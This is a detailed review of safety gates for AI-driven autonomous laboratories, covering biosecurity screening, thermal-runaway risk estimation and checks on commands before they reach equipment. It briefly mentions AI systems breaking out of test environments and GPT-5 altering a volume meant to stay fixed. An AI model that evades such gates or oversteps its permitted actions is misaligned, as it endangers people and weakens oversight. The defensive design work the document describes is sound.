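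An autonomous laboratory that makes its own DNA has no outside company to screen its orders, so it has to screen them itself. The gate should check the sequence in the final machine command, because the planner may have changed it since a person read the request. The laboratory should also screen the person behind the account, as it would a customer. A language model can write a plausible research purpose for almost any sequence, so its explanation cannot replace a permit or a call to the user's institution.

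Delley and colleagues plan to add "compositional lineage tracking" to VERID, a recent system. This would record what has gone into each container, so that the software can recognise when a series of steps would make new DNA or RNA. An automatic reviewer would then send the protocol to a biosecurity gateway with a screening tool such as SecureDNA. The gateway is a proposed extension to the existing gate, so their experiments provide no evidence of how well it would work.

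### Screening chemicals and by-products

Chemicals have their own control lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) into three schedules. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, lists further precursors for export control, and countries keep lists of controlled drugs and drug precursors. A gate should check the expected products and intermediates against these lists, as well as the ingredients. Because one chemical can have many names, the gate should compare chemical structures rather than names, and it needs rules for list entries that cover a whole family of chemicals.

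ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, was an early system with such checks. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. It searched lists of chemical weapons and precursors for a requested molecule and for similar structures. Another tool reported whether the GHS classified a substance as explosive. These checks addressed misuse directly, but they covered only one molecule at a time. They could not determine whether a waste bottle contained something incompatible or whether a flask could release its heat quickly enough.

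VERID's gate is stronger at checking combinations of chemicals. It checks proposed mixtures against a table of incompatible chemicals, using a software model that tracks what each container holds. This check is mainly for preventing accidents, and a product that passes may still be illegal or unwise to make. Delley and colleagues ran their experiments with food colouring and water, so the published runs did not seriously test the chemical rules.

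A hazard check on products starts by predicting everything the reaction could form, including gases and waste. The gate can then look up each substance and calculate whether the equipment can handle it. For example, neither baking soda nor acetic acid is on a weapons list, but 0.5 g of baking soda reacting with the acid can release about 140 mL of carbon dioxide at room temperature, far too much for a sealed 20 mL vial. The gate should require an open vessel for this reaction.

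Predictions can miss a by-product, so the laboratory also needs to check the actual products. If an instrument detects an unpredicted substance, the software should hold the sample and stop the planner from using it in another step. For a hazardous product, a second kind of measurement is worth the delay, since a match in mass alone can misidentify it.

### How OpenAI and Ginkgo checked GPT-5's experiments

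OpenAI and Ginkgo published one of the more detailed accounts of how a laboratory validates experiments written by a language model. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, and each plate tested dozens of mixtures for making a fluorescent protein. Software written with Pydantic, a tool for checking the format and values of data, examined each design before it reached the robots.

The software checked the plate layout, the control samples, the number of repeats, the permitted volumes and whether the reagents were in stock. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some failed these checks. GPT-5 chose mixtures within robot protocols that Ginkgo's staff had already written.

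In some rounds, the team also scored the designs that passed. A language model playing a principal investigator critiqued designs from the early rounds, and in the last round the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. These scores were meant to improve the science and did not assess biological danger. The early critiques showed no clear link to better results.

The team found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, after the laboratory had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed a buffer volume that was supposed to stay fixed, which pushed the total above the permitted 20 microlitres. The team then added a check for this. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left every well with only glucose and ribose. Both mistakes were harmless. The low rate of two in 480 includes only the flawed designs that the team noticed,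 so it cannot be used to estimate how often the software would miss a dangerous one.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the validation as a way to ensure that the robots could physically carry out each experiment. It treats biosecurity separately, under the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Such a policy can restrict what a model does in general, but it does not replace a check on the specific DNA that someone loads into a machine.

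The project had a simpler protection, intended or not, because people chose the DNA template, which determines which protein forms in this kind of reaction. GPT-5 could vary salts, sugars and other ingredients, but not the intended product. That product was a well-known fluorescent protein, so checking each plate for biological danger would have added little. If users or the planner could choose the template, the same validation software would leave a serious gap.

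GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new reagents, and the team bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list of ingredients. A laboratory with riskier materials should add a biosafety review at this step, since a reagent that is easy to buy may still be unsuitable.

### The biosecurity critique of AutoDNA

The issue is more pressing for AutoDNA because its planner helps determine what DNA to make. The 2025 preprint describes checks on reagents, code and instruments, but no biosecurity screening. The stock check, for example, limits what the laboratory can do without assessing whether the work should be done.

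James Zou, who wrote a commentary accompanying the *Nature* paper, argues that laboratories should screen proposed experiments before running them. Turner, who quotes him, makes a similar case and also calls for access controls and records of who authorised the work. In *Nature*'s news coverage, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that once people set up the operation, "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause experiments. Lucks and Chen seem to disagree more about how worrying it is to demonstrate such a laboratory before those measures are in place than about what a safe one needs.

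The experiments were far from making a pathogen. The strands in the preprint's storage run were eight nucleotides long, too short to encode three amino acids, and most proteins have hundreds. The synthesis also lost some strands at every step. At the reported yield of 97.7% per step, about 83% of strands were complete after eight steps, and only about 1% would be complete after 200 if the yield stayed the same. For comparison, the 2009 US draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* applied to DNA of at least 200 base pairs.

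DNA synthesis is also only part of the work of recreating a known pathogen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* describes it as support for one of the two major steps. AutoDNA's demonstrations covered only the nucleic acid part, but they show that software can design DNA sequences and improve the method for making them. The strands in this demonstration were short, but Wu and colleagues expect enzymes to make longer strands than older methods can, so later systems may not have the same limit.

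Turner's critique is strongest on who needs expertise. Turner notes that the specialists who built AutoDNA put their knowledge into the system, so users may benefit from that knowledge without having it themselves. This could help a small hospital run a diagnostic test, but it could also help someone with bad intentions. The paper does not measure how much the system would help a novice or show that a novice could do dangerous work with it. Turner therefore wants tests of the complete system, including whether its screening catches prohibited experiments before they run.

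Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, is less worried. He argues in the trade magazine GEN that an AI system could not easily make and release a virus by itself, because it would need a human accomplice and because manufacturing involves inspections and other controls. This argument is reasonable for an AI system acting alone, but it is less reassuring about misuse, where a person wants the product from the start. Manufacturing rules also often do not apply to research laboratories.

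### Products that are not on any list

Control lists contain only dangers that people have already recognised. A planner that designs new molecules or proteins can propose something that is on no list, so finding no match is very little evidence that a design is safe. Delley and colleagues raise this problem for DNA screening, because AI models can design sequences that work like known ones but look different. They favour screening that also considers what a sequence does.

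Screening for similar structures or functions catches more dangerous products, but it also stops more harmless work. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project tested 29,527 different mixtures. If a laboratory proposed that many harmless new products and its screen wrongly blocked 1% of them, about 295 would go to a human reviewer. A looser screen would reduce the reviewer's workload but let more dangerous products through.

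It is often better to limit what the planner can design in the first place. A campaign might allow changes to the ingredients but keep the DNA template fixed, as Ginkgo's did, or allow small changes to one well-studied enzyme. A specialist should review any unfamiliar product outside those bounds before anyone makes even a small amount. This will delay some good research, particularly in drug discovery, where the goal is to find new molecules, but the delay is usually worth it for a substance that could be extremely toxic or an organism that could spread.

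### Who can approve an exception

In *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) describe a scale of autonomy that separates setting the search space from choosing experiments within it. This distinction helps assign authority. A planner can choose among thousands of approved mixtures, but people should decide whether to add a new organism, gene or class of product.

Those people should be independent of the user who wants the result. A biosafety officer or review committee can decide on biological exceptions, and a chemical safety or compliance officer can decide on controlled chemicals. The software should not offer a local override where the law forbids the work or requires a government licence, because the institution has no power to make those decisions.

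An approval should name the exact product, user, quantity, room and expiry date. If the planner changes the sequence or the procedure, it should need a new approval. Permission to stop work can be much wider. A technician who sees something suspicious should be able to pause a run without proving that it is dangerous, but restarting it should require the responsible officer's approval.

Cong suggests telling the AI system that any action not stated in the protocol needs human approval. This is a good rule, but a laboratory should also enforce it outside the model. GEN's article mentions recent cases in which AI systems broke out of their test environments, and GPT-5 changed a volume that was meant to stay fixed. The synthesiser or robot should not start without a valid approval, and neither the planner nor the person making the request should be able to issue one.

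## Estimating the risk of a proposed experiment

An approval can specify the permitted materials and a maximum temperature, but a planner proposes ingredients, pump speeds and heater settings. The laboratory must therefore estimate how hot the flask could get before a gate can check the proposal against the limit. The main worry is thermal runaway, in which the heat from a reaction speeds it up, making it produce heat even faster. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* calls runaway the greatest concern when chemists scale up organic processes, and warns that optimisation algorithms may suggest unsafe temperatures or concentrations.

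### From a prediction to a decision

For a heat-producing reaction, it is useful to predict the highest temperature the mixture could reach if its cooling failed. The prediction needs a range as well as a best estimate, and the gate should compare the adverse end of the range, here the hot end, with the limit. If the limit is 100 °C, a predicted range of 60 to 90 °C passes, but a range of 60 to 130 °C does not, even though its midpoint is 95 °C.

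The gate then makes one of four decisions:

- Allow the experiment if the whole range is within the limit.
- Alter it if a specific change, such as adding a reagent more slowly, would bring the adverse end within the limit.
- Request a test if the range crosses the limit because of something unknown that a person or instrument could measure.
- Refuse it if none of these applies.

After altering a proposal, the gate should run the prediction again, because some changes that look safer make a runaway worse.

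### How hot a mixture can get

The calculation starts by assuming that no heat escapes, which engineers call adiabatic conditions. The adiabatic temperature rise is the heat that the reaction releases divided by the heat needed to warm the mixture by one degree:

ΔT_ad = Q × C / c

Here Q is the heat released per mole of reagent, C is the reagent's concentration and c is the heat capacity of one litre of the mixture. *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from ESCIS, the Swiss chemical industry's expert safety commission, uses the same formula per kilogram. A typical reaction releases about 100 kJ/kg, which gives a temperature rise of 50 °C. An undiluted dinitroaromatic compound, a relative of TNT, can release 2,000 kJ/kg when it decomposes, for a rise of 1,000 °C.

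Suppose a reaction releases 150 kJ/mol, the reagent's concentration is 2 mol/L and the mixture's heat capacity is 1.8 kJ/(L K). The temperature rise is 150 × 2 / 1.8, or about 167 K. If the mixture starts at 40 °C and a robot adds all the reagent at once, the mixture could reach about 207 °C in the worst case, which is above the solvent's boiling point of 110 °C.

The usual remedy is to add the reagent slowly. If the cooling then fails and the pump stops, only the reagent that has entered the flask but not yet reacted can heat the mixture. ESCIS calls this unreacted fraction the accumulation. It is 1 if everything goes in at the start and close to 0 if each drop reacts immediately. The highest temperature that the intended reaction can then reach is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR:

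MTSR = T_p + X × ΔT_ad

where T_p is the normal process temperature and X is the accumulation. The table applies the formula to the illustrative reaction and to a second one that releases more heat and reacts more slowly.

| Reaction heat | Method | Accumulation | Adiabatic rise | MTSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kJ/mol | All at once | 100% | 167 K | 207 °C |
| 150 kJ/mol | Slow addition | 10% | 167 K | 57 °C |
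| 200 kJ/mol | Slow addition | 50% | 222 K | 151 °C |

The last two recipes both use slow addition, but only one stays below the boiling point, mostly because its accumulation is lower. With 200 kJ/mol and 10% accumulation, the MTSR would be 62 °C, while 150 kJ/mol and 50% accumulation would give 123 °C. An instruction to add slowly is therefore an incomplete safety rule unless someone has checked that the reagent reacts about as fast as it enters.

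Accumulation also changes during a run. With a steady feed, it typically peaks when the pump has added just enough reagent to react with everything in the flask, so this is the worst moment for the cooling to fail. The formula assumes the pump stops when the cooling fails. If the pump keeps running, the final temperature will be higher than calculated.

These calculations ignore dilution by the added liquid and heat loss to the glass and the air, both of which would usually lower the temperature. They also ignore boiling. In an open flask, the boiling solvent would absorb heat and hold the temperature near 110 °C until it ran low, while a sealed flask would build up pressure. The figure of 207 °C is therefore a measure of the available energy, not a prediction of the actual temperature. The calculation also leaves out heat from any second reaction that starts at high temperature, so it could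 underestimate the hazard.

### Why cooler can be more dangerous

A gate can make a reaction more dangerous by lowering its temperature. An ESCIS booklet describes a sulfonation in which the intended reaction could heat the mixture by about 125 °C, and the mixture could then decompose and release far more energy. The booklet compares cooling failures at process temperatures of 90, 140 and 190 °C, of which 140 °C left the most time to respond. At 190 °C, the mixture was already hot enough to decompose quickly. At 90 °C, the intended reaction was so slow that a lot of reagent built up, and when the cooling failed, this reagent reacted and heated the mixture until it decomposed.

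A planner optimising for yield would not necessarily find that middle temperature, and a gate that reduced every risky temperature could move a reaction from 140 °C to 90 °C. To avoid this, the model needs to account for how the reaction rate changes with temperature, or the laboratory needs to measure the accumulation again at the new setting.

### Volume changes the energy and the cooling

At a given concentration, the adiabatic temperature rise is the same in a droplet and a tank, but the total energy released grows in proportion to the volume. The first illustrative reaction releases 300 kJ per litre, which is 0.06 kJ in a 0.2 mL well, 7.5 kJ in 25 mL and 3,000 kJ in 10 litres.

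Larger vessels also lose heat less effectively. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much heat-producing liquid but has only 100 times as much surface to cool it. ESCIS calculated the effect for unstirred spheres of a decomposing material that started at 100 °C and initially released 1 watt per kilogram. The centre of a 0.5 kg sphere warmed by only 5.8 °C, while the centre of a 50 kg sphere warmed by 200 °C in 7.4 hours.

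Small tests can make a reaction seem safer than it would be when scaled up. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* notes that chemists often don't think of Suzuki–Miyaura couplings, a common way to join carbon atoms, as a heat hazard at the bench, although they can release enough heat to cause a runaway reaction at larger scale. A gate should treat a larger volume as a new proposal even if every other setting is the same.

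### How long before a runaway

After the intended reaction has heated the mixture, a slower decomposition reaction may take over. Engineers describe its speed by the time to maximum rate, which is how long the mixture would take to reach its fastest self-heating if no heat escaped. ESCIS estimates it as:

TMR_ad = c_p R T² / (q E)

Here c_p is the heat capacity per kilogram, R is the gas constant, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the initial heat release per kilogram and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heating speeds up the reaction. For the material in the sphere calculation, the time is 6.4 hours for a start at 100 °C, 56 hours at 75 °C and 490 hours at 53 °C.

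T_D24 is the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours. For this material it is about 84 °C. Many assessments use T_D24 as the upper limit for stability because a day should give people time to notice a problem and fix it. That reasoning is weaker in a laboratory that runs unattended all weekend. TÜV SÜD Schweiz's *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (2025) recommends T_D24 for short processes and offers a stricter alternative, the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is four times the length of the process. If a robot might leave the material hot for 60 hours, the time to maximum rate would have to be 240 hours, which lowers the limit from 84 °C to about 60 °C.

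ESCIS describes an accident of this kind. On a Friday evening, a plant could not finish emptying 2,600 kg of a molten product from a heated reactor. The staff knew the product would lose about 1% a day at 90 °C and accepted the loss. Nobody stirred the product, the heat from its slow decomposition built up, and the reactor burst on Sunday evening. In a small laboratory test, the same decomposition had seemed slow because the heat could escape.

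Any intervention also has to come well before the reaction reaches its maximum rate. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* uses the term "time of no return" for the point after which even restored cooling cannot stop the runaway. The estimated time to maximum rate under adiabatic conditions (TMR_ad) is uncertain because, according to ESCIS, measurement errors, impurities and catalytic effects can change it as much as a temperature difference of several tens of degrees would. A gate should therefore use a cautious value.

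### Stoessel's criticality classes

*Thermal Process Safety* (Stoessel, 2020) uses these quantities to define five criticality classes, based on how the MTSR, T_D24 and the maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT) rank from lowest to highest. The MTT is the boiling point in an open vessel and, in a closed one, the temperature at which the pressure reaches its permitted maximum.

| Class | Order of temperatures | What a cooling failure could do | Response |
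|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR < MTT < T_D24 | The mixture neither boils nor soon decomposes | No special measures |
| 2 | MTSR < T_D24 < MTT | The same, but boiling would not prevent decomposition if the mixture got hotter | No special measures |
| 3 | MTT < MTSR < T_D24 | The mixture reaches the technical limit but does not soon decompose | Technical measures, such as backup cooling |
| 4 | MTT < T_D24 < MTSR | The mixture may decompose if boiling or pressure release does not hold the temperature down | Technical measures |
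| 5 | T_D24 < MTSR and T_D24 < MTT | The mixture may decompose before it reaches the technical limit | Redesign, or emergency measures |

If the illustrative mixtures have a T_D24 of 140 °C, the recipe with an MTSR of 57 °C is in class 1 and the one with an MTSR of 151 °C is in class 4. With a T_D24 of 90 °C, they would be in classes 2 and 5. Even a perfect model of the intended reaction could not distinguish these cases without information about decomposition.

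Programmers should be careful when they turn the classes into code. *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student report on the scheme by Prach and Zhao, describes class 5 as having an MTT above the MTSR. But one of Stoessel's class 5 examples has an MTSR of 200 °C, an MTT of 125 °C and a T_D24 of 90 °C. Software that followed the report's wording would put this example in class 4, which calls for technical measures but not a redesign. The report also assigns class 5 to the reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida, where the cooling failed in 2007 and the reactor exploded ten minutes later, killing four people.

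A class 3 reaction can still be serious. In another of Stoessel's examples, 2,500 kg of a mixture in acetone reacts at 40 °C with 30% accumulation. Its MTSR is 81 °C, well below the T_D24 of 130 °C but above acetone's boiling point of 56 °C. Boiling would release 203 kg of vapour, enough for a flammable cloud of about 5,900 cubic metres. For 25 g of the mixture, the same calculation gives 2 g of vapour and a cloud of about 60 litres, which could burn inside a robot's enclosure.

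The temperature classes account poorly for gas pressure. Prach and Zhao point out that if a reaction produces gas, the pressure can reach its limit before the liquid boils. One mixture that Stoessel tested gave off 50 litres of gas per kilogram. If 10 g of it released gas at that ratio in a sealed vial with 10 mL of empty space, the pressure would rise by roughly 50 atmospheres. A safety gate therefore needs a separate gas calculation, whatever the reaction's temperature class.

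### How likely the failure is

The MTSR describes what happens if the cooling fails, but a risk estimate must also include how likely that failure is. Stoessel multiplies the frequency of the first failure by the probability of each further condition needed for an accident. In an example for an industrial reactor, the cooling water fails once a year. There is a 20% chance that this happens during the last two hours of the feed, when accumulation is dangerous, and a 1% chance that the escaping vapour ignites. Multiplying these gives 0.002 explosions a year, or one every 500 years.

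The example includes an interlock that stops the feed, with a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and a relief valve with a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplying by these probabilities as well gives one explosion every 500,000 years. The example does not lower the estimate for an operator who has to turn on emergency cooling after an alarm, and a laboratory that is empty at night should be at least as strict. The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. If one power cut could stop the cooling pump and disable the interlock, the true risk would be much higher.

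### Four ways to predict the heat

A laboratory can measure heat directly, calculate it from a few known quantities, simulate the whole process or use a model trained on past data.

| Method | Data needed | Typical speed | Weakness with unfamiliar chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorimetry | A sample of the actual mixture | Hours to days | Covers only the mixture and conditions tested |
| Simple physical model | Reaction heat, heat capacity, accumulation | Under a second | Omits reactions that nobody thought to include |
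| Detailed digital twin | The same, plus reaction rates, stirring, cooling and live sensor data | Seconds to hours | Gives precise but wrong answers if the rates are guesses |
| Learned predictor | Many past measurements, then often just a molecule's structure | Under a second | May be badly wrong for molecules unlike its training data |

Calorimetry is the most trustworthy method for a new reaction. A reaction calorimeter is a small reactor that measures heat flow throughout a run. The difference between the heat that the added reagent could have released and the heat released so far shows how much unreacted reagent has accumulated. However, these reactors often hold one to two litres, so testing an unknown mixture in one could be more dangerous than the proposed experiment. Stoessel describes a calorimeter that uses 0.1 to 1 g, which is a better choice for the first test.

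*Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (Sheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows why the test has to include the mixture. The study tested a process for making a pesticide ingredient with nitric and sulphuric acids. All four raw materials received the lowest rating for decomposition risk, but the nitration step and the later step of quenching the mixture in water both received the highest process hazard level, 5. A gate that looked up each ingredient separately would have missed this hazard.

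Sheng and colleagues added the full adiabatic rise to the process temperature, which assumes that none of the reagent has reacted. For the nitration, which starts at 27.5 °C, this gave an MTSR of 109.4 °C, above the T_D24 of 95.7 °C. From their figures, the MTSR would fall below T_D24 if accumulation stayed under about 83%, so the rating for this step depends heavily on the cautious assumption. The quench starts at 30 °C and has a T_D24 of only 37.9 °C, so its accumulation would have to stay under 4%. They observed low accumulation during the quench and considered a runaway unlikely with careful addition, but a pump that blocked and then suddenly cleared could easily push accumulation past that limit.

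When a test detected no heat from decomposition, they set T_D24 at 100 °C below the temperature where the test ended. This is a sensible default for software, since a blank result may only mean that the test stopped too soon. Published values also need checking, because the paper gives the adiabatic rise of the quench as 191.74 K in one place and 197.14 K in another.

Simple physical models are fast enough to screen every proposal. *Safe-SDL* recommends them for routine operations and recommends detailed simulation for new materials and possible runaway reactions. Detailed simulation can capture effects that the simple models leave out, such as uneven mixing or a hot spot near the inlet, but it needs reaction rates, which nobody has measured for a new reaction.

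### What a learned predictor can do

Learned predictors are attractive because they need no sample of the new material, but their weakness is the data they learn from. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse data, selection bias and gaps between benchmark and laboratory performance among the persistent problems of chemical machine learning.

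Davis, Ullberg and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Learning for Robust Prediction of Thermal Stability*, built predictors for energetic materials, such as explosives. They collected published decomposition temperatures for molecules made only of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. Laboratories measure these temperatures with different heating rates and sample sizes, and some report the start of the decomposition while others report the peak.

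When the team trained models to predict the decomposition temperature itself, the best one was wrong by 48.9 °C on average. Its errors were larger for the least and most stable molecules, and a safety gate most needs accuracy for the least stable ones. If the errors followed a bell curve, a gate would have to subtract about 100 °C from each prediction to stay below the true temperature 95% of the time. A molecule predicted to decompose at 180 °C would then have a limit of 80 °C, and a gate this strict would reject many useful reactions.

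The team then trained models to predict the difference between two molecules, which partly cancels out the disagreements between laboratories. On molecules held back for testing, a neural network put 87% of pairs in the right order, and a simpler model based on chemical properties did so for 86%. Both were almost always right when the true difference exceeded about 250 °C. They were much less reliable for close pairs, though still better than chance.

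A ranking can help a laboratory decide which of fifty new compounds to test first, and it may indicate that a compound is less stable than a familiar one, but it cannot set a temperature limit by itself. The test covered only single compounds from one chemical family, so it provides no evidence about reaction mixtures, metals or molecules containing chlorine or sulphur.

A mixture can heat itself slowly below the temperature at which an instrument first detects decomposition, so even a perfect prediction of that temperature would not be enough to estimate the risk. In the quenched mixture that Sheng and colleagues tested, the instrument first detected self-heating at about 101 °C, but the calculated T_D24 was 63 °C lower.

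### Putting uncertainty into the decision

The four decisions are clearer with ranges instead of single values. In the illustrative table below, the limit is 100 °C, which is 10 °C below the solvent's boiling point. The reaction heat could be 15% higher or lower than the estimate, and the heat capacity is between 1.7 and 1.9 kJ/(L K). All the mixtures start at 40 °C.

| Proposal | Accumulation | Range of MTSR | Decision |
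|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kJ/mol, 2 mol/L, slow addition | Measured, 5–25% | 47–91 °C | Allow |
| 150 kJ/mol, 2 mol/L, slow addition | Never measured, 0–100% | 40–243 °C | Request a test |
| 200 kJ/mol, 2 mol/L, slow addition | Measured, 40–60% | 112–202 °C | Alter: dilute to 0.4 mol/L |
| 200 kJ/mol, 0.4 mol/L, slow addition | Any, 0–100% | 40–94 °C | Allow |
| 150 kJ/mol, 2 mol/L, all at once, method fixed | 100% | 174–243 °C | Refuse |

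The first two proposals are the same experiment and differ only by a measurement. The diluted recipe passes even if none of the reagent reacts before the cooling fails, so its safety does not depend on a good estimate of the reaction rate. But it needs five times as much liquid for the same amount of product, so the gate has to check the limits on volume and flammable solvent again.

The table combines the worst value of every quantity, which is cautious and easy to explain. When many quantities are uncertain, this can block almost every experiment. A laboratory can instead draw thousands of random combinations, calculate the MTSR for each and compare a high percentile, such as the 99th, with the limit. This requires a defensible probability for each value, which the laboratory may not have for a new reaction.

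Neither method covers errors in the model itself. If the first mixture had an unknown decomposition reaction with a T_D24 of 85 °C, its range of 47–91 °C would still look acceptable, because the calculation does not include decomposition. Testing predictions against measured reactions that the modellers did not use, preferably from a different chemical family, gives a more realistic estimate of the error. Until this has been done, it is reasonable to require a small calorimetry test for any new class of reaction, however narrow the predicted range.

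### Safe-SDL's catalyst case

*Safe-SDL* describes a case where this kind of prediction prevents a runaway reaction. An AI planner proposes injecting all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. A digital twin predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor could handle. The safety software rejects the command and prompts the planner to add the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, the twin predicts a safe temperature, and the reaction runs within its limits.

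The paper calls this a "documented intervention" and connects it with UniLabOS, a software platform for autonomous laboratories. But the figure and its accompanying text do not name the reaction or give the quantities, reaction rates, cooling capacity or any measured temperatures, so readers cannot check the 300 °C prediction or compare the predicted temperatures for the slow addition with measured ones. The case is safest treated as an illustration of how a gate should work, because it provides no experimental evidence that the twin was accurate.

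The predicted peak is at least physically possible. Heating the illustrative mixture from 40 °C to 300 °C would take 468 kJ per litre, or 234 kJ/mol at 2 mol/L, which is within the range of 55 to 560 kJ/mol that ESCIS lists for common reactions.

The proposed solution is more questionable. *Safe-SDL* says that slow addition limits the concentration of reactive material. This is true of a reagent that the reaction uses up, but a reaction does not use up its catalyst. When the catalyst goes in last, the other ingredients are already in the flask and all of their energy is available from the start. ESCIS says that the safety assessment for a process that begins with the addition of a catalyst therefore has to assume the entire adiabatic temperature rise. Adding the catalyst slowly may keep the reaction from releasing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, but if the cooling failed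 after five minutes, stopping the pump might not stop the reaction.

A factory accident in the same booklet shows the danger. Workers were making a polymer by adding acrylic acid and persulfate, which starts the polymerisation, together over two hours. The persulfate feed faltered, leaving the vessel with 80% of the acid but only 10% of the persulfate. A little more persulfate then started the accumulated acid polymerising. The temperature rose rapidly to 130 °C and the mixture burst out through the vessel's seals, even though the safety valves had opened.

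A digital twin would approve the 30-minute addition if it simulated it only with the cooling working. The gate should also simulate a cooling failure at the worst moment, and a pump that blocks and then clears. If the reaction fails those tests, a better change may be to put the catalyst in the flask first and add one of the reactants slowly, once calorimetry has confirmed that this reactant reacts as it enters.

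## Checking each action before it reaches the equipment

A prediction that slow addition is safe helps only if the pump adds the liquid slowly. Software between the planner and the pump can change a unit, switch to another bottle or send a command twice. The gate therefore has to check the final command, and the planner must not be able to bypass the gate.

### Following one command

Suppose that in the illustrative ethyl acetate campaign, the flask holds 4.0 mL of ethanol and the planner requests 2.5 mL of acetic acid from a pump. The table lists the checks for this request in a sensible order.

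| Check | What it establishes here | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission | The request comes from this campaign's planner, acting for an authorised user | An authorised user with a bad plan, or a stolen account |
| Format and units | The pump has an "add" command, and the volume is a number in mL | 25 mL typed for 2.5 mL, if the pump accepts both |
| Materials and equipment | The acid is in stock, and the pump and flask are free | A bottle with the wrong label |
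| Operating limits | The acid is under its 3.0 mL cap, and the total of 6.5 mL is under 8.0 mL | A hazard for which nobody wrote a limit |
| Predicted outcome | The mixture stays cool enough even if the cooling fails | A reaction missing from the model |
| Dispatch | The pump receives this exact command once, while the earlier answers still hold | A pump that accepts the command and then jams |
| Confirmation | The flask is about 2.6 g heavier | The same weight of another liquid |

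This order saves time because the early checks take milliseconds, while a detailed simulation can take hours. Some checks also need information from earlier ones. For example, the gate cannot add up the liquid in the flask until it has identified the unit and looked up the contents.

The planner should have its own list of permissions, shorter than its user's. If it inherits all the user's permissions, a chemist who can change the limits gives the planner that power too. Permissions can also depend on location. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a system in which an AI agent supervises optimisation campaigns, a technician can confirm the robot's set-up only on the robot's own computer. Someone in the room can see whether the vials are in the rack instead of relying on the record, as a remote user must. The system also does not start a campaign if the set-up is incomplete or the robot has no vials.

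A check can go out of date while a command waits. The instrument queue in the Toronto dye campaign holds 20 runs, and Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes per run in their simulations. At that speed, the last run in a full queue would start almost five hours after its check. By then, a technician might have replaced a bottle, or other runs might have filled the waste container. The gate should repeat the quick checks just before dispatch.

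Dispatch can also go wrong if the pump adds the acid but its reply gets lost. Software that treats the missing reply as a failure and resends the command would put 5.0 mL of acid in the flask, for a total of 9.0 mL. Adding a liquid twice can do harm, unlike setting a heater to 55 °C twice. The usual solution is to number every command and have the driver reject any command whose number matches one it has already carried out.

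Equipment can carry out a correct command incorrectly, so the result still needs to be checked afterwards. *AEGIS* (2026), a checking system for open-source pipetting robots, treats errors in the code and errors in physical execution as separate problems that need separate checks. It reports that both kinds often go unnoticed until a later test fails or someone spots an empty well.

### Safe-SDL's CRUTD sequence

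*Safe-SDL* arranges many of these checks into a fixed sequence called CRUTD, for create, read, undergo, test and do, followed by a confirmation. For the acetic acid, it would work like this:

1. **Create.** The planner submits the request, and the software logs it along with the planner's reasoning.
2. **Read.** The software reserves the pump and the flask, so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
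3. **Undergo simulation.** A digital twin simulates the whole addition, including the states between start and finish.
4. **Test.** The software compares the simulated states with the operating limits, allowing for uncertainty.
5. **Do.** The pump adds the acid. If the measurements depart too far from the prediction, the software aborts.
6. **Confirm.** The software checks that the flask has reached the intended state, then releases the pump and the flask.

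The reservation prevents a mistake that checking each command separately would miss. Without it, two planners could each read the flask's volume as 4.0 mL and request another 2.5 mL. Both requests would pass, and the flask would end up with 9.0 mL. The simulation needs to include intermediate states because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between.

The sequence has no separate step for checking permissions or units, so a laboratory would have to add those checks when the planner creates the request. It also reserves the equipment before the simulation, which could leave a pump idle for hours. For slow simulations, it may be better to simulate first, then reserve the equipment and confirm that nothing relevant has changed. *Safe-SDL* leaves results from real deployments to a future version, so there is no measurement yet of how many dangerous commands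 the sequence stops.

The name CRUTD can also mislead. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes a platform that *Safe-SDL* uses as an example, expands it as create, read, update, transfer and delete. These are types of operation, such as registering a bottle or moving a sample. The platform validates a transfer before executing it and confirms it through device feedback, but a laboratory buying "CRUTD support" should ask whether it includes a simulation.

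### Why a laboratory cannot roll back

*Safe-SDL* models CRUTD on database transactions. When a bank moves money between accounts, its database completes both the withdrawal and the deposit, or neither. If the deposit fails, the database restores the old balance, a step called a rollback. *Safe-SDL* likewise includes a rollback when an operation fails.

A rollback can undo reservations and plans, but it cannot take the acid back out of the ethanol once a pump has added it. Jim Gray, a computer scientist who helped develop the theory of transactions, recognised this limit in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. He gave the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal, which people can compensate for but cannot undo.

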